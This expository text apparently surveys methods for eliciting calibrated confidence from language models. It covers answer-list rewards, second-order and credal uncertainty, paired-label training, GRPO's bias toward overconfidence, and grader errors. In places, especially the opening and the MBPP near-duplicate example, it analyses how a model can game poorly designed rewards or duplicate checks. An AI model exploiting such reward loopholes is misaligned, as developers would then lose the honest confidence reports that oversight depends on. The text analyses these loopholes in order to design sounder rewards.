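
Suppose the designer scores only the listed answers, using the yes/no Brier score for each. An answer with honest confidence p has an expected score of −p(1 − p). Every uncertain answer therefore lowers the expected total, and the model does best by listing nothing. If it must list three answers, it can still get a perfect score of 0 by listing three that are certain to be wrong and giving each a confidence of 0. Adding a "something else" option doesn't solve the problem, because a model that lists no specific answers and gives "something else" a probability of 1 gets a perfect score under both the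 Brier and logarithmic scores.

A point for each correct answer removes the incentive, as it does in RLCR. If zᵢ is 1 when listed answer i is correct and 0 otherwise, the reward is

Σ [zᵢ − (qᵢ − zᵢ)²],

and its expected value is Σ [pᵢ² − (qᵢ − pᵢ)²]. An honestly reported answer now adds p², so the best list contains the most likely answers with their honest probabilities. If the model gives 1894 a probability of 0.5 and 1895 a probability of 0.2, it can report just these two and expect 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 points. The missing 0.3 tells the user how likely it is that the truth is not on the list.

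When exactly one answer is correct, this reward equals the full multi-outcome Brier score plus one point, with every unlisted answer given a reported probability of 0. The designer can therefore score a full distribution without listing every possible answer.

An additional answer never lowers the expected reward, so the model should fill whatever space it has, although an answer with probability 0.01 adds only 0.0001 points. Subtracting c² points per answer would limit the list to answers with probability above c. The grader also has to detect duplicates, because a model that lists both "New York" and "New York City" would otherwise earn p² twice for the same answer.

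### Training a model to list three answers

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to reason about several candidates and give exactly three different answers in one response. One version of their reward counts the correct answers. The other also asks for a confidence in each answer and subtracts the average Brier penalty:

Σ zᵢ − (1/3) Σ (qᵢ − zᵢ)².

Puri and colleagues describe this reward as inspired by proper scoring rules, and it meets the conditions above. The expected contribution of an answer is (2p + p²)/3 − (q − p)²/3, so only the honest confidence maximizes it, and a likelier answer always adds more. The reward sums the correctness points but averages the Brier penalties, so a correct answer earns three times the bonus needed to rule out deliberate errors.

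A response that repeats an answer earns nothing. On questions with one correct answer, a response loses a separate reward for correct formatting if its confidences add up to more than 1, which honest confidences never do. Puri and colleagues also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as He and colleagues did for stated thresholds.

Puri and colleagues used three datasets. DDXPlus describes patients' symptoms and medical histories, and any diagnosis on a reference list of plausible ones counts as correct. The HotpotQA questions have one correct answer but lack one or both of the relevant paragraphs. MBPP consists of short programming tasks, for which many different programs can pass the tests. For comparison, they also trained models to give one answer and sampled each model three times. The calibration error in the table is for the first answer in a list, or for the only answer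 from a single-answer model.

| Dataset | Training | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of one answer | Calibration error | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | One answer, correctness only | 0.62 | 50% | 0.34 | 1,191 |
| DDXPlus | Three answers, correctness only | 0.79 | 42% | 0.16 | 677 |
| DDXPlus | One answer with confidence | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | Three answers with confidence | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
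| HotpotQA | One answer, correctness only | 0.17 | 19% | 0.48 | 1,466 |
| HotpotQA | Three answers, correctness only | 0.27 | 19% | 0.38 | 544 |
| HotpotQA | One answer with confidence | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA | Three answers with confidence | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| MBPP | One answer, correctness only | 0.98 | 29% | 0.56 | 512 |
| MBPP | Three answers, correctness only | 1.35 | 49% | 0.54 | 235 |
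| MBPP | One answer with confidence | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| MBPP | Three answers with confidence | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

Training on lists produced more correct answers per set on all three datasets and used less than 60% as many tokens as sampling three times. Puri and colleagues define the number of correct answers sometimes as a count and sometimes as a share of the set, so comparing methods is safer than relying on the absolute values. Prompting alone had a smaller effect. When they asked the single-answer models for lists on DDXPlus, the model trained on correctness scored 0.67 and the one trained with confidence scored 0.49.

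Training on lists also produced more varied answers. When Puri and colleagues collected 30 answers per question from each correctness-only model, the list-trained model gave about eight different answers and the single-answer model about four. They also trained models to give between two and five diagnoses, and the number of correct diagnoses rose with each additional diagnosis requested.

On DDXPlus, the first answer in the list was right less often than a single-answer model's response. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so the model has no incentive to put the best one first, although Puri and colleagues observe that it usually does.

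The reward adds up each answer's own chance of being correct, so it doesn't favor variety as such, either. When several answers can be right at once, three near-copies of the answer most likely to be correct score best if they pass the check for duplicates. One MBPP task is to test whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the model's three programs convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in which intermediate results they store. The check counts them as different because their syntax differs.

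The confidence term improved the calibration of the lists on DDXPlus and MBPP. The average gap between the model's confidence that at least one answer was right and the actual frequency fell from 0.13 to 0.02 on DDXPlus, and from 0.44 to 0.26 on MBPP. On HotpotQA the gap barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.44, and confidence in the first answer was much worse calibrated than with single-answer training. Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to give three confidences that added up to 1. Fewer than 30% of its HotpotQA lists contained the right answer, so honest confidences would usually have added up to far less.

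The model failed to reach the best report under a sound reward, much like the models that kept stating the same high confidence under RLCR. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration during training. Averaging the Brier penalties may also have contributed by weakening the incentive to correct the report. If the model's beliefs are 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04 but it reports 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its expected reward is about 0.07 lower than if it had reported its beliefs. The difference would be about 0.20 if the reward summed the penalties.

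## Separating ignorance from chance

Even a full distribution doesn't show whether a model's 50% forecast for a coin comes from knowing that the coin is fair or from knowing nothing about it. Inspecting the coin could improve the forecast if the model knows nothing, but not if the coin is fair. A designer might therefore want the model to say "50%, and I know the coin is fair" or "50%, because I know nothing", whichever is true.

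To state the difference exactly, write θ for the coin's own probability of landing heads. A second-order belief is a distribution over the possible values of θ. Consider three such beliefs:

- **Fair coin:** θ is certainly 0.5.
- **Unknown coin:** every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
- **Trick coin:** the coin has two heads or two tails, with equal probability, so θ is 1 or 0.

All three give heads a probability of 50%. Researchers call uncertainty about θ "epistemic" (ignorance) and the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows θ "aleatoric" (chance).

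### Why a single toss cannot reveal ignorance

Let R be any report, such as a second-order distribution or a sentence about how well the model knows the coin. The scorer sees R and one toss. For a given θ, the expected score is θS(R, heads) + (1 − θ)S(R, tails). The model doesn't know θ, so it averages this over its second-order belief. The two scores don't depend on θ, so the average is

m S(R, heads) + (1 − m) S(R, tails),

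where m is the average value of θ. Nothing else about the second-order belief affects the expected score. Since m is 0.5 for the fair coin, the unknown coin and the trick coin, every report has the same expected score under all three beliefs, and the same reports are best. The argument also works for more than two outcomes, with a list of average probabilities in place of m.

A score for second-order reports can still be proper. For example, a designer can average the reported distribution and apply the Brier score to the result. But all reports with the same average then receive the same score, so the score is not strictly proper. No other score that compares the report with a single outcome can be strictly proper either.

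Developers have nevertheless trained networks to output second-order distributions by scoring them against single outcomes. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines the scores they used. One common design averages an ordinary score, such as the Brier score, over probabilities drawn from the reported distribution. This rewards false certainty, because spread in the report only lowers the score. Whether the toss lands heads or tails, reporting the unknown coin scores −0.33 on average, while reporting the fair coin scores −0.25. The best report therefore always puts all its weight on a single θ, even after very few tosses.

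To prevent this, some developers add a penalty for reports that differ from the uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues required that the uncertainty reported under such a score shrink as the model sees more data, and that the report settle on the true θ with unlimited data. They prove that the score fails if the penalty's weight is too small, because the model then always reports certainty, or too large, because the model then never becomes certain. Their theorems may not cover some weights between these two ranges.

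They also simulated a fair coin and computed the best-scoring report after different numbers of tosses. The table gives the entropy of that report, which is 0 for complete certainty about θ and 9.97 for the uniform distribution.

| Weight on the penalty | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

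A weight of 10 with 100,000 tosses gives the same reported uncertainty as a weight of 0.1 with 1,000 tosses. The reported uncertainty therefore depends as much on the designer's choice of weight as on the evidence.

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then looked for a result that covers scores nobody has proposed yet. They proved one theorem for categories and one for numerical outcomes, and each applies under either of two conditions. For categories, one condition is that the score varies almost continuously with the report and is higher exactly when the report gives the true outcome a higher average probability. The other covers scores that sometimes favor a report with a lower average probability for the true outcome, which can happen when a score includes a bonus for flat distributions. Bengs and colleagues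 acknowledge that the conditions don't cover every score.

They conclude that no score meeting either condition is even proper. This conclusion is too strong, because the Brier score of the average meets the continuity condition for a yes/no event and is proper. The averaging argument holds without either condition and rules out only strictly proper scores, but a designer would need a strictly proper score.

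### Sets of probabilities

A second-order distribution assigns exact weights to the values of θ, which may be more than an ignorant forecaster can honestly supply. Some statisticians and philosophers prefer to represent ignorance by a set of probabilities with no weights, called a credal set. For example, a forecaster might believe only that the probability of rain is between 0.5 and 0.7. The averaging argument doesn't apply to credal sets, because computing the average requires weights.

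Without an average, the forecaster also needs another way to compare reports. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, begin with a cautious comparison, in which one report is at least as good as another if its expected score is at least as high under every probability in the set. They prove that no score is strictly proper for forecasters who compare reports this way, and that any proper score must give every report the same points.

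Suppose the honest report is always a best report, both for sets and for single probabilities. At a rain probability of 0.6, the report "between 0.5 and 0.7" must do at least as well as "0.6", because 0.6 belongs to the set. But "0.6" must also do at least as well as the set, because it is the honest report for someone who believes exactly 0.6. The two reports therefore tie at 0.6, and by the same reasoning the set ties with the exact report at every probability from 0.5 to 0.7.

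The expected score of the set report is a straight line in the probability. If the score is strictly proper, the expected score of honest single-number reports is a curve, so the two can't be equal over a whole range of probabilities. If they were equal for the report "between 0 and 1", the entire curve would have to be straight, and essentially every report would get the same score.

In Singh and colleagues' summary of related earlier work, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 2012 that a score for sets must either give up strict incentives for honesty or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argued in 2015 that this trade-off can reward false precision. Schoenfield showed in 2017 that a continuous score is either trivial or uncalibrated in natural decision problems. These results concern real-valued scores without randomness, and Singh and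 colleagues describe them as results about continuous scores.

The Brier score illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the designer gives the report "between 0 and 1" a fixed score of −0.2, whether or not it rains. A forecaster who firmly believes the probability of rain is 0.5 scores −0.25 by saying so, and does better by pretending to know nothing. If the fixed score is −0.3, the report "0.5" scores higher than "between 0 and 1" whether or not it rains, so an ignorant forecaster does better by pretending to know the probability. If the fixed score is −0.25, the two reports always score the same.

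These results can be taken to show that set-valued belief is defective. If some precise belief scores at least as well as the set whatever happens, a person who cares only about accuracy has no reason to hold the set. The philosopher Jason Konek disagrees. He thinks sets lack a score like those for precise beliefs because of the nature of imprecision, and that this doesn't count against them. He has since proposed a family of scores for sets based on the Hurwicz criterion, which weighs the best case against the worst case. Each weighting expresses a different attitude to the risk of error, so no single standard applies to every set.

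The two readings differ on whether one forecast is a fair test of a belief, and the coin example suggests that it isn't. The fair-coin and trick-coin beliefs have the same expected score on the first toss. But after that toss lands heads, a model with the fair-coin belief should still give heads 50% on the next toss, while a model with the trick-coin belief should give it 100%.

### Scoring several tosses together

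A designer can use that difference by asking for a forecast of two tosses of the same coin. The probability of two heads is the average of θ², which equals m² plus the variance of θ. This probability is 1/4 for the fair coin, 1/3 for the unknown coin and 1/2 for the trick coin. When the logarithmic score is applied to the four possible sequences of heads and tails, a model now gets its best expected score by giving the forecast that matches its belief. A model with the trick-coin belief has an expected score of −0.69 if it gives heads-heads and tails-tails a probability of 1/2 each. If it instead claims that the coin is fair and gives each of the four sequences a probability of 1/4, its expected score is −1.39.

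Two tosses also make the variance elicitable with a single number. Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, give the score

−(r − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)²,

where r is the report and y₁ and y₂ are two independent outcomes from the same distribution. Half the squared difference between two such outcomes equals the variance on average, and squared error elicits averages. They credit a 2015 paper by Frongillo and colleagues with the related idea of flipping a coin twice to learn how confident someone is about its bias.

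If the model is unsure which distribution the outcomes come from, the best r is the average of the possible variances. For a coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, this is the average of θ(1 − θ), which measures chance alone. The total uncertainty about one toss is m(1 − m). Subtracting r from this total leaves the variance of θ, which measures the model's ignorance.

| Belief | Total | Chance | Ignorance |
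|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unknown coin | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Trick coin | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The convexity condition rules out eliciting the variance from a single outcome, but it does not prevent elicitation here. With two tosses, an even mixture of certain heads and certain tails describes the trick coin rather than the fair one. The trick coin's tosses always agree, so the correct report is still 0.

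Forecasting more tosses reveals more of the second-order belief. The probability of k heads in a row is the average of θᵏ, called the kth moment, so forecasts of k tosses reveal only the first k moments. Suppose one model holds the unknown-coin belief, and another thinks that θ is either 0.211 or 0.789, with equal probability. Their forecasts agree for up to three tosses, but the first model gives four heads in a row a probability of 0.200 and the second gives 0.194. Elicitation works in principle here, but such a small difference provides little incentive for honesty.

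Extra outcomes can also shorten a report. The sum of the squared probabilities of all possible answers measures how concentrated a belief is. With one outcome and ten possible answers, a questioner has to elicit nine numbers to compute this sum. With two outcomes, one number is enough, because the sum is the probability that both outcomes are the same. Extra outcomes also allow menus whose regions have curved borders, such as a choice between "low variance" and "high variance", which no score against a single outcome could elicit.

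Even two outcomes are not enough to elicit every property. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues show that no score on two outcomes can elicit the fourth central moment, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, as a single number. For a coin, this moment is 0.07 if the variance is 0.1 or 0.233, and 0.08 if the variance is 0.133 or 0.2. Each pair of variances averages 0.167. Mixing such coins with their mirror images, which swap the chances of heads and tails, can produce one population in which every coin has a fourth moment of 0.07 and another in which every coin has 0.08, yet pairs of tosses have the same distribution in both. A score that elicited the moment would have to make 0.07 the only best report for the first population and 0.08 the only best report for the second, which is impossible because any report has the same expected score in both.

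### Training on pairs of labels

Many training sets can supply more than one outcome per question. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that often gives a 50% probability that an X-rayed bone needs a cast. The scans given 50% may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show the need for a cast and half clearly show no need, with the model unable to tell which. One doctor's label per scan can't distinguish these cases, but labels from two independent doctors can, because the doctors would give all four combinations of yes and no equally often on ambiguous scans and would always agree on clear ones.

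Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. Their model predicts one label, then sees it and predicts a second label for the same input. They describe looking at the first label as cheating, which helps only a model that doesn't already know the distribution of labels. The estimated variance of the true probability of a label y is

(probability of y) × (probability of y after seeing y − probability of y).

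For the trick coin, the probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 1 after one head, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The fair coin's probability stays at 0.5, which gives a variance of 0. Training uses the ordinary logarithmic score on pairs, so it needs no special score for second-order beliefs.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when it is second-order calibrated, meaning that among inputs the model treats alike, its stated probability and variance match the actual average and variance of the true probabilities. A user can then use the stated variance to limit what share of the true probabilities can be far from the stated one. For example, if such a model reports a 50% chance of heads with a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of the coins that get this report have a true probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6.

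A test of the method used CIFAR-10H, a set of small images that each have labels from more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label and to estimate the squared error of that prediction. The second-order calibration error, the gap between estimated and actual squared error, was 0.018 and 0.009 for two networks trained on pairs. The best of five other methods, an ensemble of eight networks, had an error of 0.039.

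The difference grew when they scrambled part of each image and added more classes. The ensemble's actual squared error nearly tripled, from 0.053 to 0.148, but its average estimate of that error stayed at 0.014. The better of the two networks trained on pairs estimated 0.153, close to its actual error of 0.150. Agreement within an ensemble can be misleading because all its members may miss the same pattern.

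Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from pairs to any number of labels. They call a model higher-order calibrated if the second-order distribution it reports matches the mix of true probabilities among the cases that get the same report. With k labels per case, a yes/no model can learn the first k moments of this mix. Their bound on the error for the whole distribution shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of k, so halving the bound requires four times as many labels per case. Two labels are enough to separate ignorance from chance on the Brier scale used in the table of coins.

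The method can also correct a trained model. A developer groups the cases that get the same prediction, collects several labels for each case in a sample from each group, and uses the observed pattern of labels as the group's new report. By the paper's formula, about 1,000 cases with two labels each are enough to estimate a group's pattern to within 0.1 on its distance measure, with 95% probability. The guarantee holds on average over the group, so a developer can't use it to tell which scans in a mixed group are clear.

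For yes/no questions, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, replace the fixed groups with smooth curves. They add a little random noise to the model's stated probability and variance, then fit curves that predict the first label and the product of both labels from the noisy values. The product is 1 only if both labels are yes, so its average is the average of θ². Comparing the curves with the model's reports measures the second-order calibration error, and replacing the reports with the values on the curves corrects it. With n pairs, the uncertainty in the measured error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. The guarantee applies only to the noisy version of the model, so a developer would have to deploy that version.

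### Questions with one fixed answer

Repeated labels don't help if the answer never varies, because a second correct label only repeats the first. A bridge either opened before 1900 or it didn't, so in the notation of the coins, θ is 1 or 0. Every belief about the bridge is therefore like the trick-coin belief, though perhaps with unequal probabilities. If a model gives yes a probability of 0.7, it gives a probability of 0.7 to two correct labels both being yes and 0.3 to both being no.

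For a fact about a bridge, there is in one sense nothing left to separate, because all the uncertainty is ignorance. The simplest method in Johnson and colleagues' comparison assumes this for every question and measures ignorance as p(1 − p). On the images, where people really do disagree, this overstated the error by a factor of about two.

A user may still want to know how well grounded a probability is. One model might output 50% because the two archives it drew on contradict each other, and another because it has no information about the bridge. Both would predict that repeated labels agree, so no number of labels can distinguish them. Several historians would give varied answers, but scoring a model against those answers elicits a forecast of what historians say. Many medical questions have the same problem because, as Ahdritz and colleagues note, a patient's health outcome happens only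 once.

The two models differ in how they would respond to new evidence. Before anyone opens a local history book, a designer could ask each model for a joint forecast of the book's account of the bridge and whether the bridge opened before 1900. A strictly proper score elicits this joint forecast, which shows how far the book would change the model's probability that the bridge opened before 1900. The method requires evidence that the scorer can later check, and measures grounding only relative to that evidence.

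Pairs can also help if a fixed fact has many phrasings. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", with two randomly chosen true statements as responses. One response might name the digit and the other might say that it is even. A low probability for a statement can therefore mean that the model doesn't know the digit, or that there are many ways to describe it. To separate these cases, Johnson and colleagues divided the probability of a statement by its probability after the model had seen the same statement as a first response. A ratio near 1 indicates that the model knows the digit.

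For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the ratio for "Sure, that's six" was 0.25. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the share of false statements is at most one minus the average ratio, and the observed shares were usually a little below that limit. Some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. Even so, filtering answers by the ratio's distance from 1 gave error rates similar to or lower than those from filtering by probability or by agreement among samples.

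### Randomizing the decision rule

Singh and colleagues propose a remedy that works with a single outcome. A decision-maker who hears "between 0.5 and 0.7" needs a rule for combining the probabilities before acting, such as averaging them or preparing for the worst case. Under the proposal, the decision-maker announces this rule in advance and pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the eventual payoff.

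If the decision-maker announces a single rule, an honest report is optimal, but other reports can do equally well. For example, if the rule is to use the midpoint of the interval, the forecaster can report "0.6" instead of "between 0.5 and 0.7" and get the same payment. Singh and colleagues therefore have the decision-maker announce only a probability distribution over rules and draw a rule from it after receiving the report.

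Suppose the decision is simply to name a probability, with the Brier score as the payoff. The forecaster reports an interval from a to b. The decision-maker draws a number w at random between 0 and 1 and names the probability (1 − w)a + wb. For each w, the forecaster is supposed to judge the result by the corresponding point in its own interval, which is 0.5 + 0.2w if it believes "between 0.5 and 0.7". A dishonest report then lowers the expected score by the average of

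[(1 − w)(a − 0.5) + w(b − 0.7)]²

over all values of w. This is zero only if a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, so the honest interval is the only best report. Saying "0.6" loses about 0.003 points.

The method requires a decision in which different probabilities call for different actions. If the only choice is whether to take an umbrella, many intervals lead to the same actions and the same payments.

It also requires the forecaster to adopt the decision-maker's rules when judging its own reports. A forecaster that judges each report by its worst-case expected score would not report honestly. If it believes the probability is between 0.5 and 0.7, honestly reporting that interval has a worst-case expected score of −0.263, when the true probability is 0.5. Reporting exactly 0.5 guarantees −0.25, so this forecaster does better by claiming a precision it doesn't have.

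Reinforcement learning doesn't meet the requirement either. Training averages a model's rewards over actual outcomes, and nothing in that process makes the model evaluate each draw of w by a different probability. If it rains on 60% of the days that the model can't tell apart, the expected reward for an interval is −0.24 minus the average squared distance between the named probability and 0.6, so the best interval has both ends at 0.6. Training on this reward would therefore teach the model to shrink its intervals to single numbers.

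## How training can undo a sound reward

The earlier sections were mostly about which report has the highest expected score. A training algorithm works from a few sampled responses instead of that expectation, often rescales their rewards, and relies on a grader that makes mistakes. Each of these can make training favor a report other than the honest one.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

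GRPO, the training algorithm used in many of the experiments described so far, samples a group of responses to one question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes each response more or less likely in proportion to the result.

The subtraction is harmless because on average it only makes the updates slightly smaller. The division keeps updates at a similar size from question to question, but it changes the incentive when one uncertain outcome determines every score in the group.

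This happens in forecasting. Suppose the true probability of rain tomorrow is 0.8 and a model gives four forecasts: 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. Each forecast gets a Brier score against the same outcome. The table shows each forecast's result after the subtraction, with and without the division.

| Forecast | Undivided, rain | Undivided, dry | Undivided, average | Divided, rain | Divided, dry | Divided, average |
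|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.045 | 0.155 | −0.005 | −1.57 | 1.37 | −0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.035 | −0.165 | −0.005 | 1.22 | −1.46 | 0.68 |

The honest forecast of 0.8 has the best average without the division, but 0.9 does much better once the division is applied. The four scores lie about four times as far apart when it stays dry as when it rains, so the division magnifies their differences less on dry days. The heavy penalty for overconfidence on dry days made 0.8 the best forecast, and the division removes most of that penalty.

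In general, write σ₁ for the spread of the scores if the answer is yes and σ₀ for the spread if it is no. In a large group, the average result for a report r is roughly

p × (S(r, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (S(r, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average scores under the two outcomes. This is the expected score again, except that each outcome's probability is now divided by the spread of the scores under it. Training therefore behaves as if the probability of yes were

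(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

If the reports are close to 0.8, a small change in a report changes the Brier score at a rate of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 if the answer is yes and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 if it is no. The scores are therefore spread four times as widely when the answer is no. If the true probability is 0.8, the effective target is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2/4), or about 0.94.

The target then moves as the model's reports approach it. When the reports are closely grouped, the odds of the target are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current reports. If the true probability is 0.8, the true odds are 4 to 1. Reports near 0.5 have odds of about 1 to 1, so their target is about 0.8, which is correct. Once the reports reach 0.8, the target has odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Once they reach 0.94, it has odds of 64 to 1, or 0.985, and it keeps moving toward 1 as the reports rise.

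Choosing another score doesn't help. At a report of 0.8, the logarithmic score changes at a rate of 1.25 if the answer is yes and 5 if it is no, again a ratio of 1 to 4. The slope condition that Tan and colleagues give for sound rewards implies the same ratio for every smooth, strictly proper score. The division turns all of them into something like absolute error, under which the best report is 1 whenever yes is more likely than no.

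### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, discovered this bias and tested it on two tasks with the logarithmic score as the reward. The first used 10,000 artificial yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of yes. Instead of a language model, it used a table of probabilities for 99 possible reports, from 0.01 to 0.99. In the second, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The outcomes came from a real experiment with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

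They compared GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the spread of the group's rewards, and with two other algorithms that don't either. PPO subtracts a critic's prediction of the reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial | Accuracy, artificial | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
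| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial questions, the model trained with GRPO ended up reporting 0.99 for every category with a rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every other category, as expected from the moving target. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a report falls, so it hardly differed between the algorithms, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

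Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with many possible outcomes. The effective target is again each outcome's probability divided by the spread of the scores under that outcome, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. It equals the honest distribution only if all the spreads are equal. With three or more outcomes, the distortion need not be overconfidence. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model's reports are all close to an equal split but differ mainly in the probability they give the first outcome. The Brier scores then vary twice as much under the first outcome as under either of the other two. The effective target is therefore (0.33, 0.40, 0.27), which makes the second outcome the most likely instead of the first.

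Ye and colleagues trained a forecasting agent without the division. The agent, built on the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air, searched a news archive restricted to articles published by the forecast date, then gave a probability for each outcome. It trained on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, each with forecasts at three or more dates. On 230 later events, its average Brier penalty fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Most of the drop in penalty came from better use of evidence. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained model's penalty was about 0.06 lower. The articles that the trained agent found lowered the penalty by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them.

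They also ran shorter comparisons with and without the division. With the logarithmic score as the reward, the Brier penalty was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, so the model trained with the division did no better than a uniform forecast. With the Brier score as the reward, the penalty was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, but about half of this gap came from invalid outputs, which were far more common with the division. On the forecasts that were valid in both runs, the division still made the scores significantly worse, mainly through overconfidence, and didn't significantly change accuracy.

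### When the division does less harm

The bias is small if the reports are spread evenly over the whole scale or are close to 0.5, because the spreads under yes and no are then similar. It disappears if the outcome is certain, because there is only one outcome to weight.

The bias is also smaller if each response has its own outcome. In RLCR, the outcome is whether the response's own answer is right, so one group can contain both right and wrong answers. Their rewards are all divided by the same standard deviation, which in a large group changes only the size of the update. But the bias returns if the model gives the same answer in every response, because the responses are then all right or all wrong. If a model does this on some type of question and is right 80% of the time, training pushes its reported confidence above 0.8, just as it does the rain forecaster's.

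Damani and colleagues removed the division when they trained with RLCR. They followed an earlier forecasting paper by Turtel and colleagues, and thought the change might help the model learn from cases where its confidence was far off. They also sampled 32 responses per question and left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. A developer who puts the RLCR reward into a standard GRPO program is therefore using a different method from theirs. Wang and colleagues describe a version of GRPO that includes the division, which may have contributed to the persistent overconfidence they found after RLCR training.

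In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to state at each step how likely they were to finish a task. In one setup, the agent trained on recordings, so all eight samples were scored against the same recorded success or failure. On a shopping task, RLOO produced ranking scores of 0.80 and 0.88 in two runs, compared with 0.61 and 0.68 for GRPO. These results fit the analysis but don't test it directly, because the reward in these runs depended on the order of the confidences and was not a proper score.

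The division can also shift the result of rewards unrelated to confidence. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that, with a bonus for giving varied answers, the division moves the balance between two answers by up to 0.19.

### What a fallible grader elicits

Even if the algorithm maximizes the expected reward, a strictly proper score elicits the probability that the grader will accept the answer, which can differ from the probability that it is right. If the grader rejects a share a of correct answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, the best report at a belief of p is

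p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a model whose answer has probability p = 0.9 of being correct does best to report 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815. A model that is certain its answer is correct does best to report 0.9, and one that is certain its answer is wrong does best to report 0.05.

The same errors shift the point at which a model should abstain. Under Chow's rule with t = 0.75, answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being marked correct exceeds 0.75. With this grader, the model's probability that its answer is correct must therefore exceed (0.75 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 0.82. At t = 0.95, the best policy is to abstain on everything, because even a certainly correct answer has only a 90% chance of being accepted. In earlier experiments, by contrast, models got stuck abstaining on everything although a better policy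 existed.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of grader errors. They report that rule-based programs for comparing mathematical answers almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average accept only 86% to 93% of correct ones. On general science questions, the figure falls to between 35% and 58%. Language-model graders more often err by accepting wrong answers, though some reject many correct ones. The table applies the formula to three graders from the survey.

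| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Best report at p = 0.3 | Best report at p = 0.9 | Belief needed to answer at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.20 | 0.55 | never answers |

When the language model is the grader, the best reports for beliefs of 0.3 and 0.9 differ by only 0.30, so honest confidences would look much less informative than they are.

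A developer could recover the belief by subtracting b from the report and dividing by 1 − a − b, but only if the error rates were known and the same for every answer. In practice, they vary. One grader in the survey rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Training against it would make a model look far more doubtful about hard problems than it is. Error rates also change as the model improves. The same grader's catch rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger.

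*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematics graders, reports that graders most commonly reject correct answers over trivial formatting differences, such as a final period or a line break. Damani and colleagues found that grading errors could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

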